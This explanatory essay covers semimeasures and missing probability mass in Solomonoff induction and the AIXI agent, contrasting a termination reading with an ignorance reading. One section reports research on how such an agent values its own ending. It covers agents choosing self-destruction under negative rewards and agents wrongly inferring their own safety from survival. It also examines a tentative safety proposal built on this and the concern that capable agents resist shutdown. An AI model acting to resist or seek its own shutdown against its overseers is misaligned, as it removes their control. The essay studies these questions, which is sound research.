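# Missing probability mass: known risk or total ignorance?

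## How an agent's probabilities come to sum to less than one

A probability distribution assigns a nonnegative number to each possible outcome, and these numbers sum to one. Most theories of rational belief and choice assume that an agent, meaning anything that forms expectations and acts on them, has such a distribution over what will happen next. In some settings, however, the agent's probabilities sum to less than one. If they sum to 0.8, for example, the remaining 0.2 is not assigned to any particular outcome and is called the agent's missing mass. Researchers disagree about what missing mass represents, and this matters in practice because an agent's interpretation of it can change what the agent chooses.

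Suppose an agent is waiting for a coloured light. The next observation is red with probability 0.5 and blue with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 is unassigned. Red is worth 10 to the agent and blue is worth 0. With a complete distribution, the agent could calculate its expected utility by multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If red and blue each had probability 0.5, the expected utility would be 5. Here the agent can't complete the sum, because nothing determines what worth to multiply by the unassigned 0.2.

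One can treat the 0.2 as the probability of another specific event, most often that the sequence has ended and there is no next observation. One can also treat it as belief that the agent has not divided between red and blue. Because the agent knows nothing about how to divide it, a set of distributions describes its state of belief. Or one can eliminate the 0.2, most simply by scaling up the other two numbers until they sum to one.

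### Hypotheses and mixtures

An agent whose probabilities sum to less than one might have made a mistake, which it would correct once it noticed. The shortfall is harder to remove in universal prediction, the study of how to forecast a sequence while assuming as little as possible about its source.

In this field, a hypothesis is a rule that gives every finite sequence x a probability μ(x) that the observations begin with x. The hypothesis that the light behaves like a fair coin gives each sequence of n colours the probability 2⁻ⁿ. Because either red or blue must come next, the probability of x equals the probability of x followed by red plus the probability of x followed by blue.

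An agent that does not know which hypothesis is right can use them all. It gives each a positive weight w and adds up the results:

ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

Statisticians call ξ a Bayesian mixture. The agent predicts by conditioning on what it has seen, so the probability of colour a after the sequence x is ξ(xa) divided by ξ(x). Suppose the agent starts with half its weight on "always red" and half on the fair coin. Three reds have probability 1 under "always red" and 1/8 under the coin, so after seeing them the agent's weights are 8/9 and 1/9. It then expects red next with probability 17/18.

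Now suppose that the light alternates between red and blue. The first blue rules out "always red" and leaves the agent with only the fair-coin hypothesis, however long the pattern continues. The alternating pattern violates realizability, the assumption that the true process is among the agent's hypotheses. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 guarantees that the mixture's predictions converge, with probability one, to the true probabilities, but only if realizability holds. The need for realizability is a strong reason to add hypotheses. As Hutter (2003) notes in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, the larger the class, the less restrictive the assumption that it contains the truth. Universal prediction therefore takes its hypotheses from all the programs a computer can run.

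### Programs that fall silent

A hypothesis might be a program that prints red, then blue, and then checks the whole numbers one at a time for one with some special property. If it finds one, it prints red for ever. If no such number exists, it runs for ever without printing anything more. In that case, it makes the same predictions as a program that prints red and blue and then halts. Both give probability one to the observations beginning with red and blue, but probability zero to the third being red and probability zero to the third being blue.

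Such a program does not define a probability measure, the kind of hypothesis under which something always comes next. It defines a semimeasure, a function ν on finite sequences for which

ν(ε) ≤ 1, and ν(x) ≥ Σₐ ν(xa) for every finite sequence x,

where ε is the empty sequence and the sum runs over the symbols a that might come next. The semimeasure loss at x is the difference between the two sides, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define it in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*:

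L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa).

For the agent waiting for its light, the loss at the empty sequence is L(ε) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. For the program that prints red, then blue, and then halts, the loss is 0 at the empty sequence, 0 after red, and 1 after red and blue.

If programs can also use random bits, the loss can take values in between. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that reads coin flips and writes on a tape it cannot erase. Its output follows a probability measure only if, with probability one, the machine never stops writing. The loss can also occur entirely at one step. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a semimeasure with ν(ε) = 1 and ν(x) = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ for every string x of n ≥ 1 bits. Half the mass disappears before the first bit and none disappears afterwards, so anyone who sees a first bit can treat the rest as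 fair coin flips.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, measure the loss as a share of the probability assigned to x, or L(x)/ν(x). If red has probability 0.5 and the loss after red is 0.25, an agent that has just seen red is missing half its mass for the next step. The share is the figure that matters to an agent partway through a sequence, because ν(x) becomes tiny as x grows.

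We can't fix this by discarding the programs that fall silent, because no algorithm can sort them from the programs that print forever. Suppose one could. For any program q, we could write a new program that runs q without printing anything and, if q halts, prints red forever. The new program prints forever exactly when q halts, so we could use the sorting algorithm to determine whether q halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every q. Watching the programs run doesn't help either, since one that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print at the next. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that anyone who wants to list the predictors must include the defective ones.

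### Putnam's diagonal argument

One could instead admit only programs that are guaranteed to produce output, such as those written in a restricted language where every search has a fixed limit. This removes the silent programs, but every such restriction also excludes some computable pattern. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to formalize inductive reasoning as a logic.

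Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, and he proved that no method meets both requirements. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, the predictor's probabilities for the possible next symbols and adding a symbol whose probability is at most 0.5. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it.

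Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use a version of the same construction that shows what goes wrong in a mixture. After t steps, the predictor gives the sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero. A mixture that included this sequence as a hypothesis with weight w would always give it a probability of at least w. So the mixture does not include the sequence, and realizability fails even though a short program could generate it.

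The conflict also arises when an agent assigns probabilities to the sentences of a language rich enough to express arithmetic, rather than to sequences of symbols. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that in the best-known framework for such probabilities, which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, no probability function is definable in arithmetic, let alone computable. Under the paper's most natural weakening of the framework, a probability function can be defined in arithmetic but still not computed.

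Sterkenburg presents semimeasures as an attempt to escape the diagonal proof, and he explains this with an older fact about functions on the whole numbers. No program can list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input. If one could list them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return an answer, yet it would differ from every function on the list. But a program can list all the computable functions if the list may include some that run for ever on certain inputs. Then g can be on the list without contradiction, because g(n) has no value where fₙ(n) has none.

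Hypotheses raise the same problem. No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, but a program can list all the semimeasures that are *lower semicomputable*, meaning that some program approaches each value ν(x) from below through numbers that never decrease, without giving a bound on the remaining distance. Leonid Levin proved in his 1971 thesis, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010), that this larger class has a universal member, one whose value on every sequence is at least some fixed fraction of any other member's value. The computable measures have no universal member, which Levin gives as one of his reasons for introducing the larger class.

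An observation of Hutter's shows that a universal predictor must have missing mass if it is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approach it from below. Suppose two probabilities sum to one, and a program has so far established that each is at least 0.49. Then neither can be above 0.51. In general, if the probabilities of all sequences of a given length sum to one, lower bounds on all the others give an upper bound on the probability of a sequence x. Anything that is both lower semicomputable and a full measure can therefore be computed to any desired accuracy, which the diagonal argument rules out for a universal predictor.

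### The universal mixture

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 what is, in its modern form, a Bayesian mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), conventionally with w(ν) = 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾.

Here K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The mixture with these weights is called the universal mixture. An equivalent construction, up to a constant factor, feeds random bits to a universal computer and takes the probability that the output begins with x. Leike and Hutter describe how to approximate that probability by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever a program of length n has finished printing x.

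If a computable measure μ generates a sequence of bits, the squared differences between the universal prediction and the true probability of the next bit, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 times K(μ), plus a constant. Because this total is finite, the errors tend to zero. Realizability now requires only that the source be computable, or at least lower semicomputable.

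The universal mixture loses some probability mass at every sequence, however long the agent has been observing. For any sequence x, some program prints x and then stops, and the mixture gives that program's semimeasure positive weight. No semimeasure in the mixture gives the one-symbol continuations of x more total probability than x itself, and this one gives them less. The mixture therefore also gives them less total probability than x.

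Sterkenburg regards the semimeasure as "primarily a formal necessity" and is sceptical of accepting the gap in exchange for lower semicomputability. Prediction requires the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x), and although the approximations to both terms only rise, their ratio may rise or fall. He shows with a second diagonal argument that these conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. A program can approximate them only in the weaker sense that its guesses eventually settle down, with no sign of when. He also points out that someone willing to give up computability could use a mixture of only the computable measures, which rests on a more natural assumption about the world and contains no silent hypotheses.

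Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal of learning is useless unless an ordinary computer can at least approach it in the limit. If the contribution of every program with finite output is removed from the universal predictor, then for at least one choice of universal computer the result does not meet this requirement. Rescaling the probabilities does meet it, but the rescaled predictor can no longer be approximated from below. The gap is therefore unavoidable only for those who insist on a universal mixture that a program can approach from below. Either way, as Sterkenburg describes, the gap entered the theory for reasons of computability, and any meaning it has came afterwards.

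### Weight that no hypothesis receives

Probability mass can also be missing without any silent programs, because an agent's prior weights may sum to less than one. The usual definition of a mixture allows this, since it requires only that the weights sum to at most one. An agent might leave some weight unused as a reserve for hypotheses nobody has thought of.

The probabilities for the coloured light could arise in two ways. The agent may give weight 0.5 to a program that prints red for ever, 0.3 to one that prints blue for ever and 0.2 to one that prints nothing. Then ξ(ε) = 1, and there is a loss of 0.2 at the empty sequence. Or the agent may have only the red and blue programs, with the same weights, and leave the remaining 0.2 of its belief unassigned. Then ξ(ε) = 0.8, and there is no loss at any sequence.

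Then a red light appears, and both gaps close. In the first case, the observation refutes the silent program, which gave red a probability of zero. In the second, it refutes only the blue program. The unused weight drops out only because conditioning divides by ξ(x), which makes the remaining weights sum to one whether or not the agent has learned anything about the possibilities it left out. An agent that wants to keep a reserve has to restore it explicitly. The universal mixture keeps a gap without this step because it also contains programs that stop after the first red, others that stop after the second, and so on.

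### AIXI

The agent has only watched so far, but AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, also acts. At each step it chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A hypothesis is now an environment, which assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions taken so far. Those probabilities may sum to less than one after some actions. AIXI combines all lower semicomputable environments in a weighted mixture, an interactive version of the universal mixture, and follows the policy (the rule from histories to actions) with the highest expected reward.

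Short descriptions of AIXI tend to leave out the defective environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, says that AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, and stresses that AIXI is incomputable. This incomputability also limits realizability. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI is not even lower semicomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI can fall outside the class of environments the first one considers.

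For a policy π in an environment ν, the standard formula for expected reward is

V = Σₜ Σₕ γₜ rₜ ν^π(h),

where h runs over the possible histories of length t, rₜ is the reward at the end of h, γₜ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and ν^π(h) is the probability of h when the agent follows π. Different actions can leave different amounts of mass missing, so the ranking of actions depends on what the missing mass is worth. The sum runs only over percepts that arrive. Mass that goes missing adds nothing to it, exactly as if it had led to a reward of zero at every later step.

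## Reading the gap as a known risk

On the termination reading, the missing mass at a sequence is the probability that the sequence ends there, so the agent faces an ordinary risk of known size. Some papers call the end of the sequence the agent's death.

### Stopping as an outcome

*Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) describes a simple process that behaves this way. Someone tosses two coins at a time, writes 0 if the first lands heads, writes 1 if both land tails, and otherwise stops for good. At each step, 0 has probability 1/2, 1 has probability 1/4, and stopping has probability 1/4. The sequence therefore begins with 01 with probability 1/8. The continuations 010 and 011 have probabilities 1/16 and 1/32, which add up to 3/32, so the semimeasure loss at 01 is 1/32. This equals the probability that the person writes 01 and then stops, so counting the finite sequence 01 as a possible outcome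 accounts for all of the missing probability.

The same move works for every semimeasure. A probability measure over sequences normally covers only infinite ones. Suppose we add all the finite sequences to the outcome space, each standing for the possibility that the observations consist of exactly that sequence and no more. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for any semimeasure ν with ν(ε) = 1, there is exactly one probability measure P on the extended space for which

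ν(x) = Σ_y P(xy) + P(xA^∞) for every finite sequence x.

The sum runs over all finite sequences y, including the empty one, and P(xy) is the probability that the whole sequence is xy. The last term is the probability that the sequence is infinite and begins with x. So ν(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x, whether or not it ends. Hay had proved the same correspondence in 2007.

To find P(x), we can write this equation for x and for each one-symbol continuation xa, and then subtract the second group from the first. Any sequence that goes on past x counts once on each side and cancels. Only the sequence that is exactly x remains, which gives

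P(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa) = L(x).

The losses therefore fix the probability of every finite sequence, and the infinite sequences get whatever mass is left. In Hay's example, the chance of reaching n digits is (3/4)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so P gives all its mass to finite sequences. Wyeth and Hutter's semimeasure loses half its mass before the first bit, so P gives 1/2 to the empty sequence and spreads the other 1/2 over infinite sequences of fair coin flips. The universal mixture loses some mass at every finite sequence, so each one has a positive probability of being the whole sequence.

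The theorem requires ν(ε) = 1. If an agent assigns some of its prior weight to no hypothesis, ν(ε) is below one before any sequence begins, and the theorem does not show that this shortfall is the probability of the sequence ending. The termination reading can account for programs that stop producing output, but not for that unassigned weight.

Given P, an agent can reason about endings as it reasons about anything else. After seeing x, it conditions on x and assigns probability L(x)/ν(x) to the sequence being over. If another symbol arrives, it drops every hypothesis under which the sequence had certainly ended.

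Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, argues that this is how we should use the universal mixture. He imagines a black box of unknown origin that has fallen to Earth and stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. A "two-way" method of prediction divides all the probability between 0 and 1, while a "three-way" method also gives some to the possibility that the box never stamps another digit. Solomonoff wanted a two-way method, so he rescaled the mixture's probabilities to sum to one. Campbell would leave them alone, because a universal computer running on random bits can print 0, print 1 or print nothing more, as can the black box.

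He adds that we can never rule out the third. The second law of thermodynamics suggests that every source of symbols will stop eventually, and some stop at a predictable point. Campbell borrows an example from the computer scientist C. S. Wallace, in which a process prints data about each stable isotope in order of atomic weight. It stops after lead-208, the last stable isotope. Someone who has read enough of the output should be able to predict this, but a two-way method gives the ending no probability.

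Campbell's main argument concerns what the mixture can learn. Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires the predictor to dominate the true source, which means giving every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability the source gives it. The rescaled mixture dominates every computable measure. Campbell shows that the original mixture also dominates every computable semimeasure, even if endings are among the things to predict. Hay calls this stronger property strong dominance and shows that the usual constructions of the universal mixture have it.

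This is an advantage, but a smaller one than "convergence" suggests. A sequence ends only once, so there is no long run in which predictions of its ending could improve. Strong dominance guarantees only that the mixture gives the ending at least a fixed fraction of its true probability, and that fraction may be tiny. Whether the mixture predicts the stop at lead-208 depends on whether programs that stop there are about as short as programs that print the same data and continue.

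### What stopping is worth

For the agent waiting for its coloured light, stopping has probability 0.2. If d is the worth of stopping, the expected utility of waiting is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × d = 5 + 0.2d.

The extension theorem gives the 0.2 but not the value of d. Suppose the agent could take a sure 6 instead of waiting. It should wait if d is above 5 and take the 6 if d is below 5. The value of d might be 0 if a dead light is merely a burnt-out bulb, or −1,000 if the light is the only warning signal in a mine. Someone has to choose this number without help from the agent's probabilities.

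Wyeth and Hutter state explicitly that anyone who adopts the termination reading must assign a utility to every finite history as well as every infinite one. The agent can then maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense defined by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The utility of stopping can depend on what came before, so it can differ between an ending after a long and successful history and an ending at the first step.

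The one restriction is that the utility function must be continuous. Two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities, even if one then ends and the other goes on. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that is rewarded only the first time it presses a button, and gets 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. It must press at some point to get anything, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

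Most work on AIXI never chooses d explicitly, because the formula for expected reward already fixes it. Martin and colleagues show this by comparing two ways to model the end of an agent. In the first, the environment produces no further percept, and the agent can't act again because its policy maps only histories ending in a percept to actions. In the second, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave, and receives the same percept for ever.

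They then convert the first model into the second. Starting from an environment μ, they build a new environment μ′ by adding one percept with zero reward. This percept takes the probability missing from μ and, once it appears, repeats forever. All other percepts keep their old probabilities, so the probabilities in μ′ sum to one. Theorem 5 of the paper shows that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ. The proof splits the sum of expected rewards into histories without the new percept, which contribute what they did before, and histories that end in it, which contribute zero.

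An agent that maximises expected reward with missing mass therefore behaves exactly like one that expects to end up in a state worth zero. Martin and colleagues point out that the agent needs no explicit representation of death to behave this way. But the zero comes from a chosen formula, and a designer could instead add the absorbing state explicitly and give it any other reward.

Even for agents that count rewards, the formula has an alternative, an older version of AIXI's value function that sums rewards only over histories that reach a fixed final step. If an agent earns 10 and its history ends before that step, the older formula doesn't count the 10. The two formulas agree for complete probability distributions, but Martin and colleagues cite a proof by Leike and Hutter that they differ for a mixture of semimeasures. The newer formula makes more sense on the termination reading, since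 an ending shouldn't cancel rewards the agent has already received.

Because ending the sequence implicitly has a value of zero, whether the agent avoids it can depend on the sign of the possible rewards. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its true environment and has a fatal action, one that would end the sequence immediately and with certainty. They assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise there is nothing to decide. If all possible rewards are zero or above, that action must have positive value, so the agent prefers it to the fatal action (Theorem 7). If all possible rewards are negative, every action that lets the agent continue has negative value, so the agent chooses to end the sequence (Theorem 8).

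In an environment without missing mass, the two agents could behave identically, because adding the same amount to every reward changes the value of every policy equally and leaves their ranking the same. With missing mass, the ranking can change because the value of stopping stays at zero while the other rewards shift. Rewards from 0 to 1 make stopping the worst possible outcome, and rewards from −1 to 0 make it the best, though a designer may think that choosing between these ranges only sets the scale.

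The two theorems cover only actions that are certain to end the sequence immediately, so they don't imply that an agent with positive rewards avoids every risk. If accepting a 1% chance of stopping now would double its later rewards, then under the same formula, the agent should accept.

Martin and colleagues suggest a use for Theorem 8 in AI safety, where designers usually worry that a capable agent would resist being switched off. An agent with negative rewards would want to end its own history, so it might destroy itself once it was able to, before it could improve itself towards superintelligence. They call the idea tentative and accept that a self-destructive agent would also be dangerous and would need a safe way to destroy itself. The idea also assumes that the agent expects its observations to end when its hardware does, and there are reasons to doubt that it would.

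### Learning from survival

AIXI has to estimate the risk of stopping from its mixture because the true environment is unknown to it. If the true environment is a computable measure, there is no risk, and the estimate correctly tends to zero (Theorem 9). The results are more surprising for environments where the risk is real.

Suppose the coloured light goes out for good with probability 0.2 at each step, while red and blue keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. In the safe, renormalised version of this risky environment, red has probability 0.625, blue has probability 0.375, and the light never goes out. Whichever colour appears, its probability is 1.25 times as high in the safe environment as in the risky one. The ratio of the agent's belief in the risky environment to its belief in the safe one is therefore multiplied by 0.8 each time a colour appears.

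If the agent starts with equal weight on the two environments, then after ten lights the ratio is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The agent's weight on the risky environment has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.1, and its estimate of the risk at the next step from 0.1 to about 0.02. After twenty lights, the estimate is about 0.002, although the true risk is still 0.2.

Theorem 10 generalises this to any environment with missing mass, provided that both it and its renormalised version are in the mixture. The ratio of the agent's belief in the original environment to its belief in the renormalised one never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a step at which it might have stopped. Surviving more risk therefore makes the agent more confident that it is safe. Martin and colleagues attribute this to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when an observer can receive certain evidence only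 under certain conditions. Only the end of the agent's history would favour the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that.

Indirect evidence does not help the agent choose between these two hypotheses either. If the agent watches other agents' lights go out one after another, the renormalised environment predicts those observations just as well, because it keeps the relative probabilities of all percepts unchanged. It differs only in that the agent's own light never goes out.

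The agent's calculation is correct. If we created many agents, put half in each environment and looked at those that had seen ten lights, about 90% would be in the safe one. The survivors in the risky environment have drawn the wrong conclusion, but with equal starting weights, an agent there has only about an 11% chance of lasting long enough for the ratio to reach 0.11.

The same trade-off holds when the safe environment starts at a disadvantage. In the universal mixture, the renormalised environment might need a longer program and so start with less weight. If it needs 20 more bits, it starts with about a millionth of the risky environment's weight. The agent would have to survive about 62 steps for the two weights to become equal, and at a risk of 0.2 per step, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million.

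Theorem 11 extends the result from this pair of hypotheses to AIXI's whole mixture. If the true environment μ is computable and has missing mass, then for any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimated probability of stopping tends to zero along the history it actually experiences. The proof adds up the squared differences between the predictions of the mixture ξ and those of the renormalised environment μₙ over all steps:

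Σₜ E_μ[(μₙ − ξ)²] ≤ Σₜ E_μₙ[(μₙ − ξ)²] ≤ ln 2 · K(μₙ).

The first inequality holds because renormalising never lowers the probability of a history, so weighting the differences by μₙ can only increase the total. The second is Solomonoff's error bound, which applies because μₙ is a computable measure. As the total is finite, the differences must tend to zero. The predictions of μₙ sum to one at every step, so the sum of ξ's predictions must tend to one and the missing share to zero. This argument depends on AIXI's complexity-based prior weights. Theorem 10 also applies to other mixtures, but Theorem 11 does not in general.

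Theorem 11 is weaker than it looks. Martin and colleagues state that the estimate converges with probability one in the true environment. But if the light goes out with probability 0.2 at every step, it will almost certainly go out at some point, and then no history lasts long enough for the estimate to converge. The proof's bound in the renormalised environment, where histories never end, is more informative. It describes what AIXI would come to believe if it kept surviving.

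AIXI can nevertheless keep believing in dangers it never tries. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent on a cliff, where staying put is always safe and jumping off is certain to end the sequence. AIXI never jumps, so its history contains no risk. A rival environment in which the jump is harmless assigns the same probabilities to everything AIXI observes, so the relative weights of the two environments never change. AIXI learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". It could become sure that the risk was unreal only by taking it and surviving.

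A scheduled ending works similarly. The process that prints data about isotopes has no chance of stopping partway through, so reading one more page of its output is no evidence against the hypothesis that it stops at lead-208. Survival is evidence only against hypotheses on which the agent could already have stopped, not those on which it could stop only later or in a different sequence of events.

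### Endings and silent programs

These results all treat missing mass as the probability of an ending. They don't establish whether AIXI's missing mass has anything to do with endings in the world. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong arguments that semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death, and there are reasons to think either could occur without the other.

A program can stop even when nothing has been destroyed. The universal mixture gives more weight to shorter programs, so it gives a relatively large share of probability to stopping after sequences that a short program can print before it halts, such as a run of exactly 1,000,000 reds. A run of 837,461 reds probably needs a longer program, because the program has to contain the number. This weighting tends to make the millionth red an especially likely place to stop, even though round numbers are no more dangerous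 than others.

An agent can also expect to be destroyed without expecting its observations to end. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that it models itself as standing outside the environment it acts on. The paper compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who can see a character die and still be looking at the screen. Likewise, AIXI might predict that if someone smashed its hardware, its camera would show darkness and its actions would have no further effect. Darkness is still a percept, so a program can go on outputting it forever without losing any probability mass.

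This weakens the proposal to make dangerous agents destroy themselves. If an agent expects darkness with a reward of −1 at every step after its destruction, it gains nothing by destroying itself. Theorem 8 would still hold, but it would apply to whatever the agent expected to end its percepts, which could be something other than its destruction.

Martin and colleagues can reply that they use "death" only to mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. With that definition, the theorems are correct whatever happens to the hardware, but we can learn less from them about how an agent would treat its own destruction or an attempt to switch it off.

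Sterkenburg raises a different objection. Part of the appeal of universal prediction is that we can encode any prediction problem as a binary sequence, so he asks why we should not also encode the possibility that the universe ends or the light goes out. For example, we could write red as 00, blue as 01 and "no more lights" as 11 followed by zeros for ever. An ordinary measure over infinite sequences could then describe a light that goes out.

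Missing mass would then look redundant, but it would still be there, because a universal mixture over the encoded sequences would contain programs that stop producing output without ever printing 11. There would be two ways for the light to end. Martin and colleagues notice the same duplication in their own framework, where an environment can have both an absorbing state and missing mass. They can use Theorem 5 to treat the two as equivalent if the absorbing state has zero reward. With any other reward, the agent places different values on two outcomes that are both supposed to be its death.

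The best reply is to take the semimeasure literally, as a description of how the data arise. On this view, the agent supposes that a machine running on random bits produces its observations. Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues (2017) note that such a machine induces a semimeasure whenever its output might stop. If Campbell's black box contains such a machine, the semimeasure loss is the probability that its output stops. Campbell finds no principled reason to treat the symbols a program prints as a hypothesis about the source but dismiss it as meaningless when the program stops printing.

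The literal view also suggests an answer to Sterkenburg's question. We can encode an ending only if something prints the code for it. A computer stuck in an endless loop doesn't print that code, and no general method can detect every such loop and add it.

Hutter's argument that a lower semicomputable universal predictor must have missing mass applies here too. If we add an explicit "stopped" symbol with probability equal to the loss, the universal mixture becomes a full measure, and no program can approach all its values from below. We can therefore encode the ending of a particular well-understood process, but if we do this for the whole mixture, we lose lower semicomputability, the property semimeasures were meant to secure. Sterkenburg doubts that this property matters much and may accept losing it.

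The termination reading also has a computability problem. A program's successive estimates of the loss, like those of the mixture's conditional probabilities, may rise and fall, so an agent that treats the loss as a known risk "knows" it only in an idealised sense.

Sterkenburg agrees that a machine running on random input may be the most natural interpretation of a semimeasure, but he sees two difficulties. This interpretation changes the original problem, which was to predict a sequence that always has a next symbol, and it leaves unclear what it means for predictions to converge to the truth if the true process may stop.

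Whether the literal view applies depends on why someone uses the universal mixture. It suits the black box, which could really contain a machine that halts. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that one can also use the mixture as a practical way to combine many predictors, without assuming that any of them is true. When one of those predictors fails to make a prediction, the user has no particular reason to expect the observations to stop.

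## Reading the gap as total ignorance

On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes that another light will appear. The light will be red or blue, so the missing 0.2 belongs to one colour or is split between them, and the agent knows nothing about how to divide it.

### Completions

A completion is a full probability distribution that keeps the probabilities the agent has already assigned and allocates all the missing mass. If all 0.2 goes to blue, then red and blue each have probability 0.5. If it all goes to red, then red has 0.7 and blue has 0.3. Every split in between is also a completion, so red's probability can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and blue's anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

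With red worth 10 and blue worth 0, the expected utility of waiting is 10 times the probability of red, so it lies between a lower expectation of 5 and an upper expectation of 7. Under the termination reading it was 5 + 0.2d, and someone had to choose d, the worth of stopping. Here there is no d, because all the missing mass lands on outcomes whose worth the agent already knows. However, the agent no longer has a single expected utility for waiting. If it could take a sure 6 instead, waiting would be better under some completions and worse under others, and the agent would need a further rule to decide.

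A credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a set of distributions that together represent one state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each hold a complete opinion. The committee's opinions contain more information than the range of probabilities for each outcome. Suppose one ticket pays 10 if the light is red and another pays 10 if it is blue. The first is worth between 5 and 7 and the second between 3 and 5, so someone who knew only the ranges could conclude only that the pair is worth between 8 and 12. But every member of the committee values the pair at exactly 10, since one of the tickets must pay.

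### The core of a semimeasure

In a sequence, mass can go missing at many points, and a completion can give the mass lost at each point only to sequences that continue from there. Suppose that red and blue keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 at every step. The loss at the empty sequence is 0.2, which can go to any infinite sequences of colours. The loss after a first red is 0.1, which can go only to sequences that begin with red. The semimeasure gives "red, then blue" a probability of 0.15. A completion can add up to 0.2 from the first loss and 0.1 from the second, so the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.45. Later losses don't raise the upper limit, because any loss after "red, then blue" is already part of the 0.15.

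Wyeth and Hutter make this precise by extending the semimeasure ν from finite sequences to events, where an event S is a set of infinite sequences:

ν(S) = P(S) + Σₓ L(x).

The sum runs over the finite sequences x whose infinite continuations all lie in S, and P is the measure from their extension theorem. The loss at x therefore counts towards S only if it would end up in S however a completion allocated it. The core is the set of all full probability measures p on infinite sequences for which

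p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every event S.

We only need to check events of the form "the sequence begins with x", because their probabilities determine the rest. So a completion of ν is a full measure that gives every finite sequence at least as much probability as ν does.

This allows more freedom than completing each step separately. If an agent chose a probability for red between 0.5 and 0.7 at every step, an unbroken run of reds would have probability zero, because 0.7ⁿ tends to zero as n grows. But the core contains a measure that assigns the 0.2 missing at the start, the 0.1 missing after one red, the 0.05 missing after two and so on to the sequence "red for ever", giving it a total probability of 0.4. The agent can therefore be much more ignorant about the distant future than the ranges for the next light suggest.

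The name "core" comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people divide what they earn together. In *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) define the core of a game as the set of all divisions of the total that give each group of players at least what the group could earn alone. If red and blue are the players, red can earn 0.5 alone, blue can earn 0.3 alone, and together they earn 1. The missing mass is the 0.2 that they earn only by cooperating, and the core contains every way of sharing it.

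Some games have no such division. If each pair of three colours had to receive at least 0.9, the three pairs would need a total of 2.7, but each colour belongs to two pairs, so in any distribution the total is exactly 2. A semimeasure can't make inconsistent demands like these, because its missing mass can always go somewhere. It also satisfies a condition called convexity,

ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B.

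*Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) notes that, for a convex function ν, the smallest probability that any member of the core gives to an event is the value ν gives it. We can therefore recover ν from its core, so replacing the semimeasure with its core loses no information.

Unlike the termination reading, the core also covers an agent that leaves 0.2 of its prior weight unassigned instead of giving it to a silent program. The two agents agree on the probability of every sequence of at least one colour, so the same full distributions complete both.

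### The Choquet integral

An agent does not have to search through the core to find its lower expectation. It can calculate the number directly from ν with an integral that the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in the 1950s. For a utility function f that is never negative, the Choquet integral is

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db,

where ν(f ≥ b) is the value that ν gives to the event that utility is at least b. With a full probability distribution, this is the ordinary expected value.

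If there are finitely many outcomes, we can do the calculation by hand. We list the outcomes from best to worst, take the drop in utility from each to the next, and multiply it by the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose that blue is now worth 4 instead of 0. The agent gets at least 4 whichever colour appears, and it gets 6 more if the colour is red. The integral is

6 × ν(red) + 4 × ν(red or blue) = 6 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 7.

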